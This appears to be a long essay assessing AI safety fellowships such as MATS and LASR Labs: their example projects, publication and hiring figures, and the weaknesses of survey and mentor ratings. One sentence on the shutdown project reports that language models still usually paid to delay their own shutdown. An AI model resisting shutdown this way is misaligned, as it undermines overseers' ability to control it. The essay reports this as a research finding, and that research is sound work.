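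Researchers usually check a latent by looking at the examples on which it is most active. This can't reveal absorption, because "short" would never appear among those examples. That limitation is worrying for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception.

One reader of the team's forum post about *A is for Absorption* suggested that spelling may be an odd special case. The team replied that absorption should occur wherever a common concept always accompanies a rarer one, as "noun" accompanies "dog", but said this was still untested. Another reader asked why absorption was a fault, since a latent described as "starts with E, except elephant" could be perfectly accurate. That is true, but a person can only use such a latent if they know the exceptions, which seem arbitrary until someone looks for them.

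The four fellows, Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar, share first authorship and also built a website for exploring the results. They ran out of time to try a possible remedy, in which a second autoencoder breaks down the latents of the first. A researcher who had worked on that method suggested training the two autoencoders against each other, so the paper gave specialists at least one new experiment to consider.

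An early version of *A Is for Absorption* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and NeurIPS 2025 selected the paper for an oral presentation. Bloom, who had been a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda, now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. Satvik Golechha, a co-author who was then independent, works on the same team. LASR Labs lists him among its recent supervisors.

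### The mouse and the cheese

The MATS project also began with a network that someone else had trained. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had rewarded it for guiding a mouse through mazes to cheese, which during training always lay within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In winter 2022-23, during MATS's third cohort, Alex Turner and two fellows, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, tried to find out why, and whether they could change where the mouse went by intervening inside the network.

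*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that was easier to study than a language model in several ways. The network, which steered a mouse through a maze, had only 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so the team could directly calculate its choice at any square. They could also see immediately whether a change had worked, because the mouse went somewhere else.

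Mini suggested drawing an arrow on every square of a maze to show where the mouse would probably go from there. The team had been watching individual runs, in which chance plays a large part, and the arrows quickly corrected several mistaken ideas. Grietzer used statistics on 8,000 mazes to work out which factors predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese, then tested the predictions on 2,000 others. They were right 83.3% of the time, a modest improvement on the 69.1% he would have got by always guessing "cheese". One of the four factors predicted the opposite of what the team expected, and they reported that they didn't understand why.

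The most informative early result came from a simple idea of Turner's. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference in its internal activity. They called this difference, a list of 32,768 numbers, the cheese vector. When they subtracted it from the network's activity throughout the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. At the point where the mouse had to choose a path, the median probability of taking the one to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes.

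Adding the vector had almost no effect. If subtracting it had removed the mouse's motivation to find cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the vector did not come simply from disturbing the network.

Grietzer proposed that the vector made the network ignore cheese at one particular location. If so, a vector from one maze should work in a different maze with the cheese in the same place, and it did. This is the clearest example in these projects of a fellow practising research judgment. The mentor thought of the experiment, but the fellow came up with a better explanation of the result and made a prediction that could have disproved his explanation.

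Grietzer then looked through the parts of the network that the cheese vector affected and noticed that one of them, channel 55, had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Turner guessed that moving the positive values would move the mouse. The team set one number in the channel to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. This worked reliably in the upper right and less well elsewhere.

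A further check gave weaker support. The team replaced the activity of 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese with activity from other mazes. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the swap should have made no difference when both mazes had the cheese in the same place. The mouse's move probabilities changed by an average of 0.88% in that case and 1.26% when the cheese was somewhere else. Turner thought the result was a little weaker than their explanation predicted, and the team published it anyway.

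Turner also wrote down his probability that similar subtraction could quickly change a language model's values. He began at 60%, dropped to 35% after vectors for other objects failed in the maze, and rose to 65% a few days later because of new results. A fellow who watches a mentor do this can see how much each result should change a researcher's mind, which a finished paper rarely shows.

The team posted its findings on 11 March 2023, and the paper version, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, followed in October. In May of that year, Turner and others published a way to steer GPT-2-XL, a language model, by adding what researchers call a steering vector to its internal activations. By January 2024, they had done the same with Llama 2, a more capable model.

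The maze project was one of several starting points for the technique, and the one that led Alex Turner's own group to language models. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already used differences between vectors to change the style of sentences, earlier work on a "truth vector" inspired Turner's idea, and other groups were developing similar methods at the same time. MATS's profile of him, *Alex Turner*, therefore gives the maze project a little too much credit when it says the project introduced the technique.

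Other MATS teams built on the method. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy used sparse autoencoders to measure what a steering vector does to a model, since its effects are hard to predict. MATS counts 61 citations of the paper.

Turner reports that Lisa Thiergart, a fellow from the same cohort, helped set up the maze paper, worked on GPT-2-XL, and became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on security for AI systems. Mini and Grietzer co-authored the maze paper.

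Turner's stream has also trained a mentor. Alex Cloud joined it as a fellow in summer 2024, began mentoring alongside Turner in the next round, and took a job at Anthropic. Fellows from that round worked on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a NeurIPS 2025 spotlight paper. Unlearning means training a model to lose a dangerous ability, but the ability often returns after a little more training. The team found that it returns less easily if a fresh model is trained to imitate the one that went through unlearning.

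One of those fellows, Alex Infanger, said that Cloud taught him to design, code and run experiments efficiently and to write well. Turner publishes comments like this to attract applicants, so they show what a fellow can learn in the stream but not what most fellows learn.

### What the projects share

In each project, someone else had already done much of the slow work, so the fellows could spend most of their time testing the central idea. DeepMind had trained the autoencoders, Langosco and colleagues had trained the mouse, and Thornley had written the theory. The 2026 shutdown team could also reuse the reward function.

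They also worked in settings where they could recognise a right answer. A program can check that "short" starts with S, and anyone can see where the mouse goes. The shutdown team could calculate the ideal score before training an agent. A newcomer who can check an answer without asking the mentor can make many more decisions alone.

The drawback was that each team studied something simpler than the danger that motivated it. Spelling stood in for deception, and coins stood in for the goals of an advanced agent. Results can change a lot in settings closer to the real problem. In the shutdown work, the gridworld agents became almost perfectly neutral, but the language models still usually paid to delay shutdown.

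The teams had enough results to write up early, but took months or years to finish. The absorption team released its paper in 2024 and presented it at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. The maze paper came seven months after the first post. Thornley and colleagues were still revising their paper in May 2026, nearly two years after its first version. A mentor who wants a fellow to have a published paper should ask who will do the work after the first write-up and who will pay for it.

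The projects varied more in how much freedom the fellows had. Thornley and Turner each brought the main idea, and the fellows' judgment mattered most after the results came in. Grietzer had to explain why the cheese vector failed in other mazes, and the absorption team had to explain why a good detector missed an ordinary word. A mentor who supplied those explanations might have finished the project sooner, but the fellows would have missed the most useful practice it gave them.

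### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

All of these projects were chosen because they worked. They produced papers, forum posts and fellows who could point to the work, while a team that used the same design and found nothing probably left much less of a record, so the features these projects share may be just as common among projects that failed.

Looking only at successful projects can easily mislead. Suppose a programme runs 100 projects, 80 of which use existing materials and a test with known answers, and 10% of projects succeed with or without this design. Eight successful projects will have the design and two won't. If someone picks three of the ten successes at random, the chance that all three have the design is (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or about 47%. The design would then seem to explain their success, even though it made no difference.

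The cases are even weaker evidence about training. Chanin was already helping to build the main software in his field, so he might have written a similar paper without LASR Labs. Ziakas moved to Imperial and Thiergart took jobs after their projects, but nobody knows what either would have done otherwise. Co-authorship shows that a fellow contributed to a result, but it doesn't measure how much they improved at research.

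To find out how often the design works, a programme could record, before a cohort's projects start, whether each one has existing materials, a test with known answers and a question from the mentor. Two years later, it could check which results other people had used and what each fellow was doing, including those whose projects produced nothing. Mentors might give the safest projects to the strongest fellows, so the programme would also need to compare fellows who had similar skills when they arrived.

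## What do the publication and hiring figures show?

The programmes publish figures that cover hundreds of fellows, which give a better idea of how often fellowships succeed than a few successful projects can. MATS has released the most detail, in an alumni survey and a review of one extension phase, both from 2024. LASR Labs gives its results in calls for applicants, including *LASR Labs* by Riggs and Robertson (2025). For SPAR, Kairos counts people and publications, but no hiring rate seems to be public.

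| Figures | People covered | Publications | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts (46% response) | 68% had published alignment research | 49% working or interning on alignment or control; 29% researching independently |
| MATS review of the April to July 2024 extension | 36 fellows, 18 of whom answered a follow-up about five months later | About 75% published in some form | 61% full-time on AI safety; 22% doing some related work |
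| LASR Labs, call for winter 2027 | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given | Three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, call for winter 2027 | 631 alumni in all | More than 215 publications | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| Kairos on SPAR, autumn 2025 | More than 800 people supported | More than 50 publications | Some job offers, no rate |

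LASR Labs has the highest percentage of people working in the field, but the programmes' figures are not directly comparable. Each programme counts a different group of people, at a different time after they finish, and uses its own definition of working in the field.

### Half the alumni did not answer

MATS surveyed alumni who had finished its first four cohorts, between winter 2021-22 and summer 2023. The 72 who replied were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 in total and about 85 did not reply. About 49 of the 72 had published. The share of all alumni who had published was therefore between 31% (49/157), if none of the other 85 had, and 85% (134/157), if all of them had.

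The same calculation works for any survey. When a share r of people answer, and a share p of those have published, the true figure lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − r, which here is 54 percentage points. A larger survey with the same response rate would have the same gap. The usual margin of error for 72 people would be only about 11 points either way, but it assumes that respondents were a random sample, and alumni chose whether to answer.

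Neither limit is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 68%. If non-respondents were half as likely to have published as respondents, the share for all alumni would be about 50%. But busy, successful researchers also ignore surveys, and the answers don't show which group was larger.

Only 18 fellows, half of the total, answered the follow-up to the extension. If the 75% figure for publications came from those 18 alone, the true share among all the fellows could be anywhere from 38% to 88%. The figure may not have come from them alone, because 75% of 18 isn't a whole number and MATS also drew on what its staff knew.

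MATS can narrow these ranges without more survey replies, since papers and jobs are usually public. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS said that the survey data were incomplete and that it was looking up each person's employer separately. Its later headline percentages may come from that work, but it publishes them without describing its method.

### What counts as a publication?

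The most common type of publication in the alumni survey was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use. MATS gives the share as 45% but doesn't make clear whether this is of alumni or of publications, so readers can't work out how many of the 49 had a peer-reviewed paper.

A forum post can still matter more than a paper. The post about the mouse and the cheese had already led to work on language models before the paper came out. But many posts lead to no further work. One alumnus with about ten project ideas told MATS they wanted results that other people would use in their own work, not a write-up that got some upvotes and then was forgotten.

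Conference papers are easier to count, but MATS gives two figures for those too. MATS says in the summary of its extension review that 57% of the fellows who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the cohort. Later in the review, it says that around 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. In a cohort of 36, the first figure would mean about 15 people and the second about 21.

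These fellows were not typical. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for the extension, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and their success in finding funding, and gave them four more months to finish. Many said that the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could judge, and that after ten weeks they were far from having publishable results. Publication rates therefore depend heavily on who pays for the months after the main programme.

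LASR Labs has a simpler record because every team has to write a paper. According to Riggs and Robertson, four of the five teams in 2023 had papers accepted at a workshop or conference, and all five papers from 2024 were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, so the three main-conference papers in 2025 are a stronger result. But LASR Labs doesn't say how many teams submitted papers, so the success rate can't be calculated. The feature absorption paper is also counted twice, as a 2024 workshop paper and as a 2025 conference paper.

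Working in teams raises the share of fellows who publish. If teams in 2023 and 2024 had three or four members, as they do now, the nine papers from those years would have given about 27 to 36 people a publication. Nine MATS fellows who each wrote a paper alone would have produced as much research. The share of fellows who publish is more useful to a fellow who wants a publication, while the number of papers is more useful to a funder who wants research.

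MATS's totals have grown quickly:

| Call for applicants | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, ninth cohort | 115+ | 5,200+ |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 215+ | 17,000+ |

Between the last two calls, publications rose by 43% and citations by about 130%. Older papers keep collecting citations, so the rise in citations doesn't show that newer fellows do better work. MATS may also have changed what it counts, since it has at different times described the totals as preprints, papers and "research publications".

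MATS reports an h-index of 59, which means that 59 of its publications have at least 59 citations each. That is more than a quarter of the total, so the citations don't all come from one or two famous papers. This gives a little more evidence of how widely researchers use the work, but a citation may be a passing mention, and AI papers collect those quickly.

Kairos reports 50 publications from 800 people in SPAR, a much lower rate per person than MATS's. In teams of about four, 800 people would make about 200 projects, or one publication for every four projects. SPAR fellows also work far fewer hours. If MATS's 631 alumni each put in 400 hours, MATS gets one publication for about every 1,200 hours of fellows' work, not counting extensions. If SPAR's 800 people each put in between 65 and 260 hours, SPAR gets one for every 1,000 to 4,200 hours. Per hour, SPAR's part-time fellows may publish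 about as often as MATS fellows or several times less often. The two programmes may define a publication differently, and neither says how much of the work fellows did after their projects officially ended.

### What counts as working in the field?

In the alumni survey, 78% of respondents worked or interned on alignment or control, or did alignment research independently. Because some alumni didn't respond, the share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The 78% also includes independent researchers in very different situations, who may have a generous grant and a clear agenda or may be filling time between job applications. One alumnus described the work as "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

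Alumni also chose their own categories, and some jobs fit more than one. MATS identified three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. MATS had originally listed five people but later corrected this.

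The survey is limited evidence of success in applying for jobs. MATS found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Even if all of them gave details, only about 25 of the 72 respondents, or 35%, had accepted a job through these applications. MATS doesn't report how many people applied and failed in the first round, so the 54% isn't a first-round pass rate.

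The extension review gives a more detailed picture of a much smaller group. The percentages in MATS's follow-up correspond to these numbers of people:

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Established organisation | 3 |
| Co-founder of a new safety organisation | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| No paid position | 3 |

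These add up to 18 with only one of the two figures MATS gives for fellows hired by established organisations. One figure is about 17% of fellows, or three people. The other is 6%, or one person, at technical safety organisations. Both can be true if the other two people went to a different kind of employer, and one fellow did join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) in a technical role outside safety.

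Most of the fellows had wanted to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. Midway through the main programme, their mentors had judged that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. The follow-up took place before that year was over and reached only half of the extension fellows, so a few may have succeeded later or without MATS hearing about it.

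Fellows from other cohorts have reached frontier labs. One from summer 2023, according to MATS, published a paper on steering Llama 2 and then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. The paper won an award at a leading language-processing conference. In the call for its ninth cohort, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that count also covered government bodies, think tanks and small nonprofits, so the number at frontier labs could be much lower.

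LASR Labs doesn't define which work counts toward its 90% figure. The employers it names include the UK AI Security Institute, an OpenAI evaluations team, the EU's AI Act office and a grantmaker, so the figure covers more than research. In September 2025, Riggs and Robertson added that "many more" alumni had continued working with their supervisors or were researching AI safety in a PhD. Only 10% of alumni were outside the original figure, so either it already included some of these people or "many more" was careless. The call for winter 2027 uses "many" instead and repeats the 90%, though new cohorts had graduated in the meantime.

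The share of alumni that MATS reports as working in AI safety or security has fallen from 80% to 75%. The first figure, from the call for its ninth cohort, covers those who graduated before 2025. The second, from the call for winter 2027, covers those who graduated before 2026. Newer graduates have had less time to find work, which could explain the change. If they make up a third of the larger group and the earlier alumni have stayed at 80%, a rate of 65% among the newer graduates would bring the total down to 75%. A harder job market or earlier alumni leaving the field could also have lowered the total, and MATS gives no breakdown by cohort.

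Even a perfect count of jobs would be weak evidence about the projects. One alumnus said that their skills and a workshop paper from MATS led directly to a job in alignment. But another fellow might do a poor project and still get hired because the mentor saw how well they recovered from it, or because they were already a strong engineer.

### What would have happened anyway?

Programmes that choose the best applicants will have successful alumni even if they teach nothing. MATS accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023-24, and Rocket and colleagues call the people who just missed a place "generally quite talented". They say that MATS would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Kidd says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some of whom have already done AI safety research.

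When the winter fellows arrived, MATS asked what they would most likely have been doing that winter without it:

| Alternative | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Working at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Up to 37% would therefore have been doing alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor. One fellow expected to do similar research more independently, and another would have joined the Astra Fellowship, which ran in Berkeley at the same time. These fellows may still have gained a lot from MATS, but their later work can't all be credited to it.

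Kidd suggests comparing MATS with what junior researchers would otherwise do, which is to apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope to find a mentor. He says fellows who had already done safety research generally believed MATS was much better than their alternatives, or that it was critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. The comparison is reasonable, but the fellows had tried only one of the options.

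MATS reports that 78% of respondents to the alumni survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published, so the 78% must refer to a smaller group, presumably those with a publication to describe. If that means the 49 who had published, about 38 gave one of these answers. But "possibly" might mean a 10% chance, and MATS doesn't say how many people chose it.

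Fewer alumni reported specific effects. 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% thought it had made the quality "much higher". People find it hard to judge such things about their own lives. The person who listed two conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, answered that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences, but readers can't tell.

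Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. His claim is more convincing because he explained how MATS helped. He said that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them watch one another's research progress before committing to anything. Others may have benefited in the same way, since 63% of surveyed alumni met a research collaborator through MATS. But MATS chose Hobbhahn's testimonial for its website, and an organisation like Apollo is far from a typical result.

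A few alumni described drawbacks. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another had expected to spend the time learning to code. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure the change was good. Publication and hiring rates don't capture these drawbacks, because the first two people would still count as successes if they later wrote a paper.

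Limited places also make the figures harder to interpret. One winter mentor thought that without their stream, two fewer people would probably have done a fellowship of this kind, but not necessarily the two they supervised, since at least one of those had an offer from another mentor. A fellow with several offers gains little from any one offer. The person who gains most from an extra mentor may be an applicant further down the list whom a different mentor takes on.

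### Comparing the last accepted with the first rejected

A programme could learn much more by following the applicants it nearly accepted. If a mentor ranks the applicants and accepts the top six, the fifth and sixth probably differ little from the seventh and eighth. Later differences between the two pairs are more likely to come from the programme than from ability. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

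Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of narrowly accepted applicants work in AI safety two years later, compared with 55% of those narrowly rejected. The programme's estimated effect on these people would be 15 percentage points, although it would advertise the 70%. The comparison could also include the papers each group wrote and whether other researchers used them.

One cohort would be too small for this comparison. If each of 20 mentors had two applicants on each side of the acceptance line, the programme would compare 40 accepted applicants with 40 rejected ones. If about half of each group ends up in the field, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a 15-point effect or produce a difference that large when there is no effect. Five such cohorts would give 200 people on each side and a standard error of 5 points.

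MATS already collects much of the data needed to compare fellows with rejected applicants, because mentors rank applicants. Someone rejected by one mentor may get a place with another, so the study would have to limit the rejected group to people who got no place at all, and compare them with fellows whom the same mentor ranked just above them. It should also look up papers and jobs in public records, because rejected applicants would probably answer surveys even less often than alumni do.

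Many rejected applicants would join LASR Labs, SPAR or another fellowship, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option. That would help an applicant choose between programmes, but a funder deciding whether fellowships are worth funding would need a comparison with people who did none. The study would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection. Rocket and colleagues believe that most of MATS's impact comes from its most promising applicants, so a small effect near the cut-off would not settle whether the programme as a whole was worth its cost.

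Choosing at random among nearly equal applicants would give a cleaner answer. A mentor who can't decide between four people for the last two places loses little by drawing lots, and the programme gets two groups to compare that differ only by chance. Some mentors may dislike admitting that they can't tell the four apart.

Outside evaluators could make such a study more credible, but they are hard to find in a small field. Holton and Yagudin assessed AI Safety Camp, a similar programme in which teams work with a mentor for a few weeks. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, and both of the firm's directors, including Yagudin, were alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclosed this and said that Holton had investigated independently, though the organisers could comment before publication.

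### What do employers look for?

Programmes count publications partly because fellows need them to get jobs. After winter 2023-24, more fellows named their publication record as an obstacle than anything else. But employers seem to care more about having worked with a candidate, or about a recommendation from a trusted researcher who has. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and found that this was the strongest evidence for hiring someone, ahead of qualifications, interviews and even publications.

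Employers rely on recommendations because they have too few senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. They look for people who need little supervision, since a bad hire uses up time they can't spare. They give far more weight to a recommendation from a known safety researcher who can compare the fellow with many others. A general reference doesn't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS suggests that each fellow leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

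A mentor who chose the question, designed the experiments and decided when to stop can truthfully praise the fellow's speed but not their independence, because they haven't seen the fellow work independently. Some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision, and they wanted to see candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them see four to five times as many people but produce less research. Employers could use a trial to judge whether someone fits a particular team, and a longer project to judge whether they can choose a direction and change it.

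The kind of researcher employers want depends on the organisation. For Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, MATS carried out 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. It sorted people into iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda; connectors, who create new agendas; and amplifiers, who manage projects and help others do research. MATS ranked the needs of each type of employer as follows:

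| Employer | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

By late 2025, technical employers still preferred iterators, but most of those interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI tools than juniors were, because they could spot badly designed code that juniors often accepted. The fellows in MATS's two detailed reviews looked for work before most of this happened, so their hiring rates may be a poor guide for someone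 who finishes a fellowship in 2027.

These forecasts come from interviews, and nobody has tested them properly. When a commenter asked how accurate the 2024 predictions had been, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, though its impression was that the three types still made sense and the emphasis was shifting. MATS also chose whom to interview and has an interest in finding that fellowships matter for hiring.

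The interviews help explain why the extension fellows found frontier labs so hard to enter. Labs separate safety research from building safety measures into products, and they fill many of the product roles from their own engineering staff. The product work takes skills that people usually learn over years in industry. Most fellows who completed a survey at the end of the extension worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned job requirements of three to five years' engineering experience, which a three-month research project cannot supply. MATS suggests letting fellows contribute to large shared codebases, which would at least show employers how they work with other people's code.

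Policy employers most wanted people with direct experience of government, though MATS held fewer interviews in policy. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and reading alone doesn't teach this. The interviewees thought a placement with a congressional office, think tank or agency improved a fellow's chances of being hired far more than a policy project done in isolation. A mentor who can't arrange a placement could still have the fellow brief an official on the findings and then revise the proposal, which would give the mentor something specific to write about in a reference.

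## How do programmes measure growth in research skill?

Papers and job offers don't show how much a fellow learned, so programmes also try to judge skill directly, usually by asking people for their opinions. PIBBSS, a fellowship that helps researchers from other fields move into AI safety, reports that one mentor in its 2024 round called some of the work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". MATS has published more systematic ratings, the most detailed of which are from winter 2023-24.

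### Four questions, asked twice

At the start and end of that winter's programme, fellows rated themselves from 1 to 10 on technical depth, breadth, research taste and theory of change. Rocket and colleagues attached descriptions to certain scores so that two fellows who chose the same number would mean roughly the same thing. For depth, 1 was a complete novice, 5 was average for a researcher in the area and 10 was world class. For breadth, a fellow at 10 could convince a researcher from any major alignment organisation that they were fluent in its agenda. The taste scale was the most detailed:

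| Score | What the fellow can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lot of guidance on direction |
| 3 | Is often unsure, without help, when to drop one direction for another |
| 5 | Notices when they are stuck, but may not find a better direction |
| 8 | Usually finds and follows productive directions alone |
| 10 | Could lead a research team |

The average rating for taste rose by 1.35 points. On this scale, a 5 means noticing that one is stuck and an 8 means usually finding a good direction alone, so the average gain was less than half the distance between the two. That seems plausible for ten weeks.

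In summer 2023, MATS had no starting score for technical skill, so at the end it asked fellows how much they had improved compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer. They answered on a scale from 1 (no extra improvement) to 10 (a significant amount). Rocket and colleagues also measured taste and theory of change only at the end, by asking how much each had improved.

| | Fellows, winter 2023-24 (change) | Fellows, summer 2023 | Mentors, winter 2023-24 | Mentors, summer 2023 |
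|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | +1.53 | 7.2 out of 10 for improvement | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Breadth | +1.93 | +1.75 (change) | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 6.9 out of 10 for improvement | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | 5.9 out of 10 for improvement | 7.0 | No figure |

Only the breadth figures allow a direct comparison between the two cohorts, and they are similar. The summer question about technical skill had fellows compare what they learned with what they would have learned elsewhere, which they had to imagine. The winter question has a real starting point but lacks that comparison, so the +1.53 includes the improvement a fellow would probably have made by doing research alone for those ten weeks.

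Breadth rose most in the winter, even though fellows spent most of their time on one project. They may have had more to learn about other people's agendas, and a newcomer can learn a good deal about those from informal conversation.

### Why a score can fall when skill rises

Some fellows scored themselves lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that scores may have varied from day to day because fellows couldn't see their earlier answers, or that fellows may have realised they had understood less than they thought.

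Suppose a fellow arrives having heard of every major organisation and gives themselves 6 for breadth. After ten weeks of talking to people at those organisations, they realise they should have said 3 at the start, and now choose 5. MATS would record a fall of one point, although by the fellow's new standard they have gained two. Fellows whose scores rose may have changed their standards too, so the average change could understate how much fellows learned.

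Other biases raise scores. Fellows have just spent ten weeks on hard work they chose to do, and most liked the programme, so they have reason to believe they improved. Participants in quite different programmes report large gains too. *Underrepresented Minority High School and College Students Report STEM-Pipeline Sustaining Gains* describes a summer health research programme at Loma Linda University whose participants also rated themselves from 1 to 10 before and after. Their ratings for conducting research and for scientific writing rose the most.

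MATS could account for fellows' changing standards by also asking them at the end how they would now rate the research skills they had when they arrived. But fellows who want to feel the time was well spent may rate those earlier skills too low.

### What mentors' ratings add

Mentors have seen more research than fellows and know what good work looks like. That winter, they rated their fellows once, halfway through the programme. Rocket and colleagues compared these ratings with the average of each fellow's starting and final self-ratings. Mentors tended to rate fellows higher than fellows rated themselves.

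*Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students’ Research Skills* found the opposite, with undergraduates rating their own abilities higher than their faculty mentors did. MATS fellows may judge themselves harshly because they come through a very selective process and then work among others who did too. Or their mentors may be generous. In summer 2023, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.0 for technical depth, on a scale where 5 was the average researcher in the area. Taken literally, those ratings put the typical fellow, who had come to MATS for training, already well above average for the field.

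Mentors have reasons to rate generously. They chose these fellows, and their endorsement helps decide who gets an extension, so a mentor who wants the project to continue gains nothing by giving a low score. Mentors also apply different standards, as Rocket and colleagues warned after the summer, and this makes average ratings hard to interpret. For example, in a comment on the following winter's retrospective, MATS said that mentors from frontier labs gave their fellows an average of 7.3 for how much they cared about good outcomes from AI, while other mentors gave 8.0. MATS thought that the lab mentors might be stricter, that their fellows might be less motivated, or both. The two groups of mentors rated different fellows, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

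Even a fair rating halfway through the fellowship would not measure growth, because a fellow rated 7 for taste in week five may have arrived at 4 or already been at 7.

Some direct evidence also suggests that mentors and students both judge research skill badly. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compared independent scores for science and engineering graduate students' written research proposals with what the students and their faculty mentors said were the students' strengths and weaknesses. Students and mentors mostly named different strengths and weaknesses. When they named the same one, they disagreed about the student's ability in 44% of cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring. In most categories, neither group's views matched the independent scores more often than chance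 would predict.

Mentors' judgements and proposal scores may disagree partly because mentors see things a proposal can't show, such as how quickly a student finds a bug. But if faculty who have supervised a student for months can't predict how well that student's proposal will score, a rating of 7.2 for a fellow's research taste after five weeks is weak evidence.

### Forecasts that nobody has scored

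Halfway through the same winter, MATS asked mentors what each fellow would be likely to achieve in the next year "if they wanted to". Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from the safety team at an AI lab, and 9 could found a new safety research organisation.

Forecasts are more useful than ratings because events can prove them wrong. MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparison of these forecasts with what happened. The closest evidence is its follow-up of the 36 fellows who stayed for the extension. On the higher of its two figures, about 21 of them had a peer-reviewed paper by December 2024. Even if all 21 had first-author papers at top conferences, 22 of the cohort's other 27 fellows would also have needed one to bring the total to 43. In the follow-up, only one fellow had become a founder,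 and none of those who aimed for a frontier lab had clearly succeeded.

Fewer fellows had probably done these things than mentors thought capable of them. The mentors may still have been right, because the follow-up was early and incomplete, and a fellow who never applied to a lab may not have wanted to. MATS's wording allowed for this, so a mentor can explain away almost any failure by saying that the fellow wanted something else.

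MATS could fix this by asking for the probability that a fellow will have a first-author paper accepted at one of a few named conferences by a fixed date. It could then score each mentor by taking the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), squaring it, and averaging over fellows. This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose a mentor gives each of ten fellows a 77% chance and three succeed. The score is

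(3 × 0.23² + 7 × 0.77²)/10 ≈ 0.43.

A mentor who forecast 30% for everyone would score 0.21, and one who knew nothing and forecast 50% would score 0.25. After a few cohorts, MATS and the employers who rely on those mentors' recommendations would know whose forecasts to trust.

### Grading work without knowing who wrote it

Judges who don't know the fellow could avoid most of these problems by marking the fellow's work. MATS already collects marks for research plans and closing talks, and the talks averaged 86 out of 100 in winter 2023-24. But each fellow wrote one plan and gave one talk, so there was no earlier plan or talk to compare them with. Talks also averaged 86 the summer before, which suggests that the marks may not show differences between cohorts very well either.

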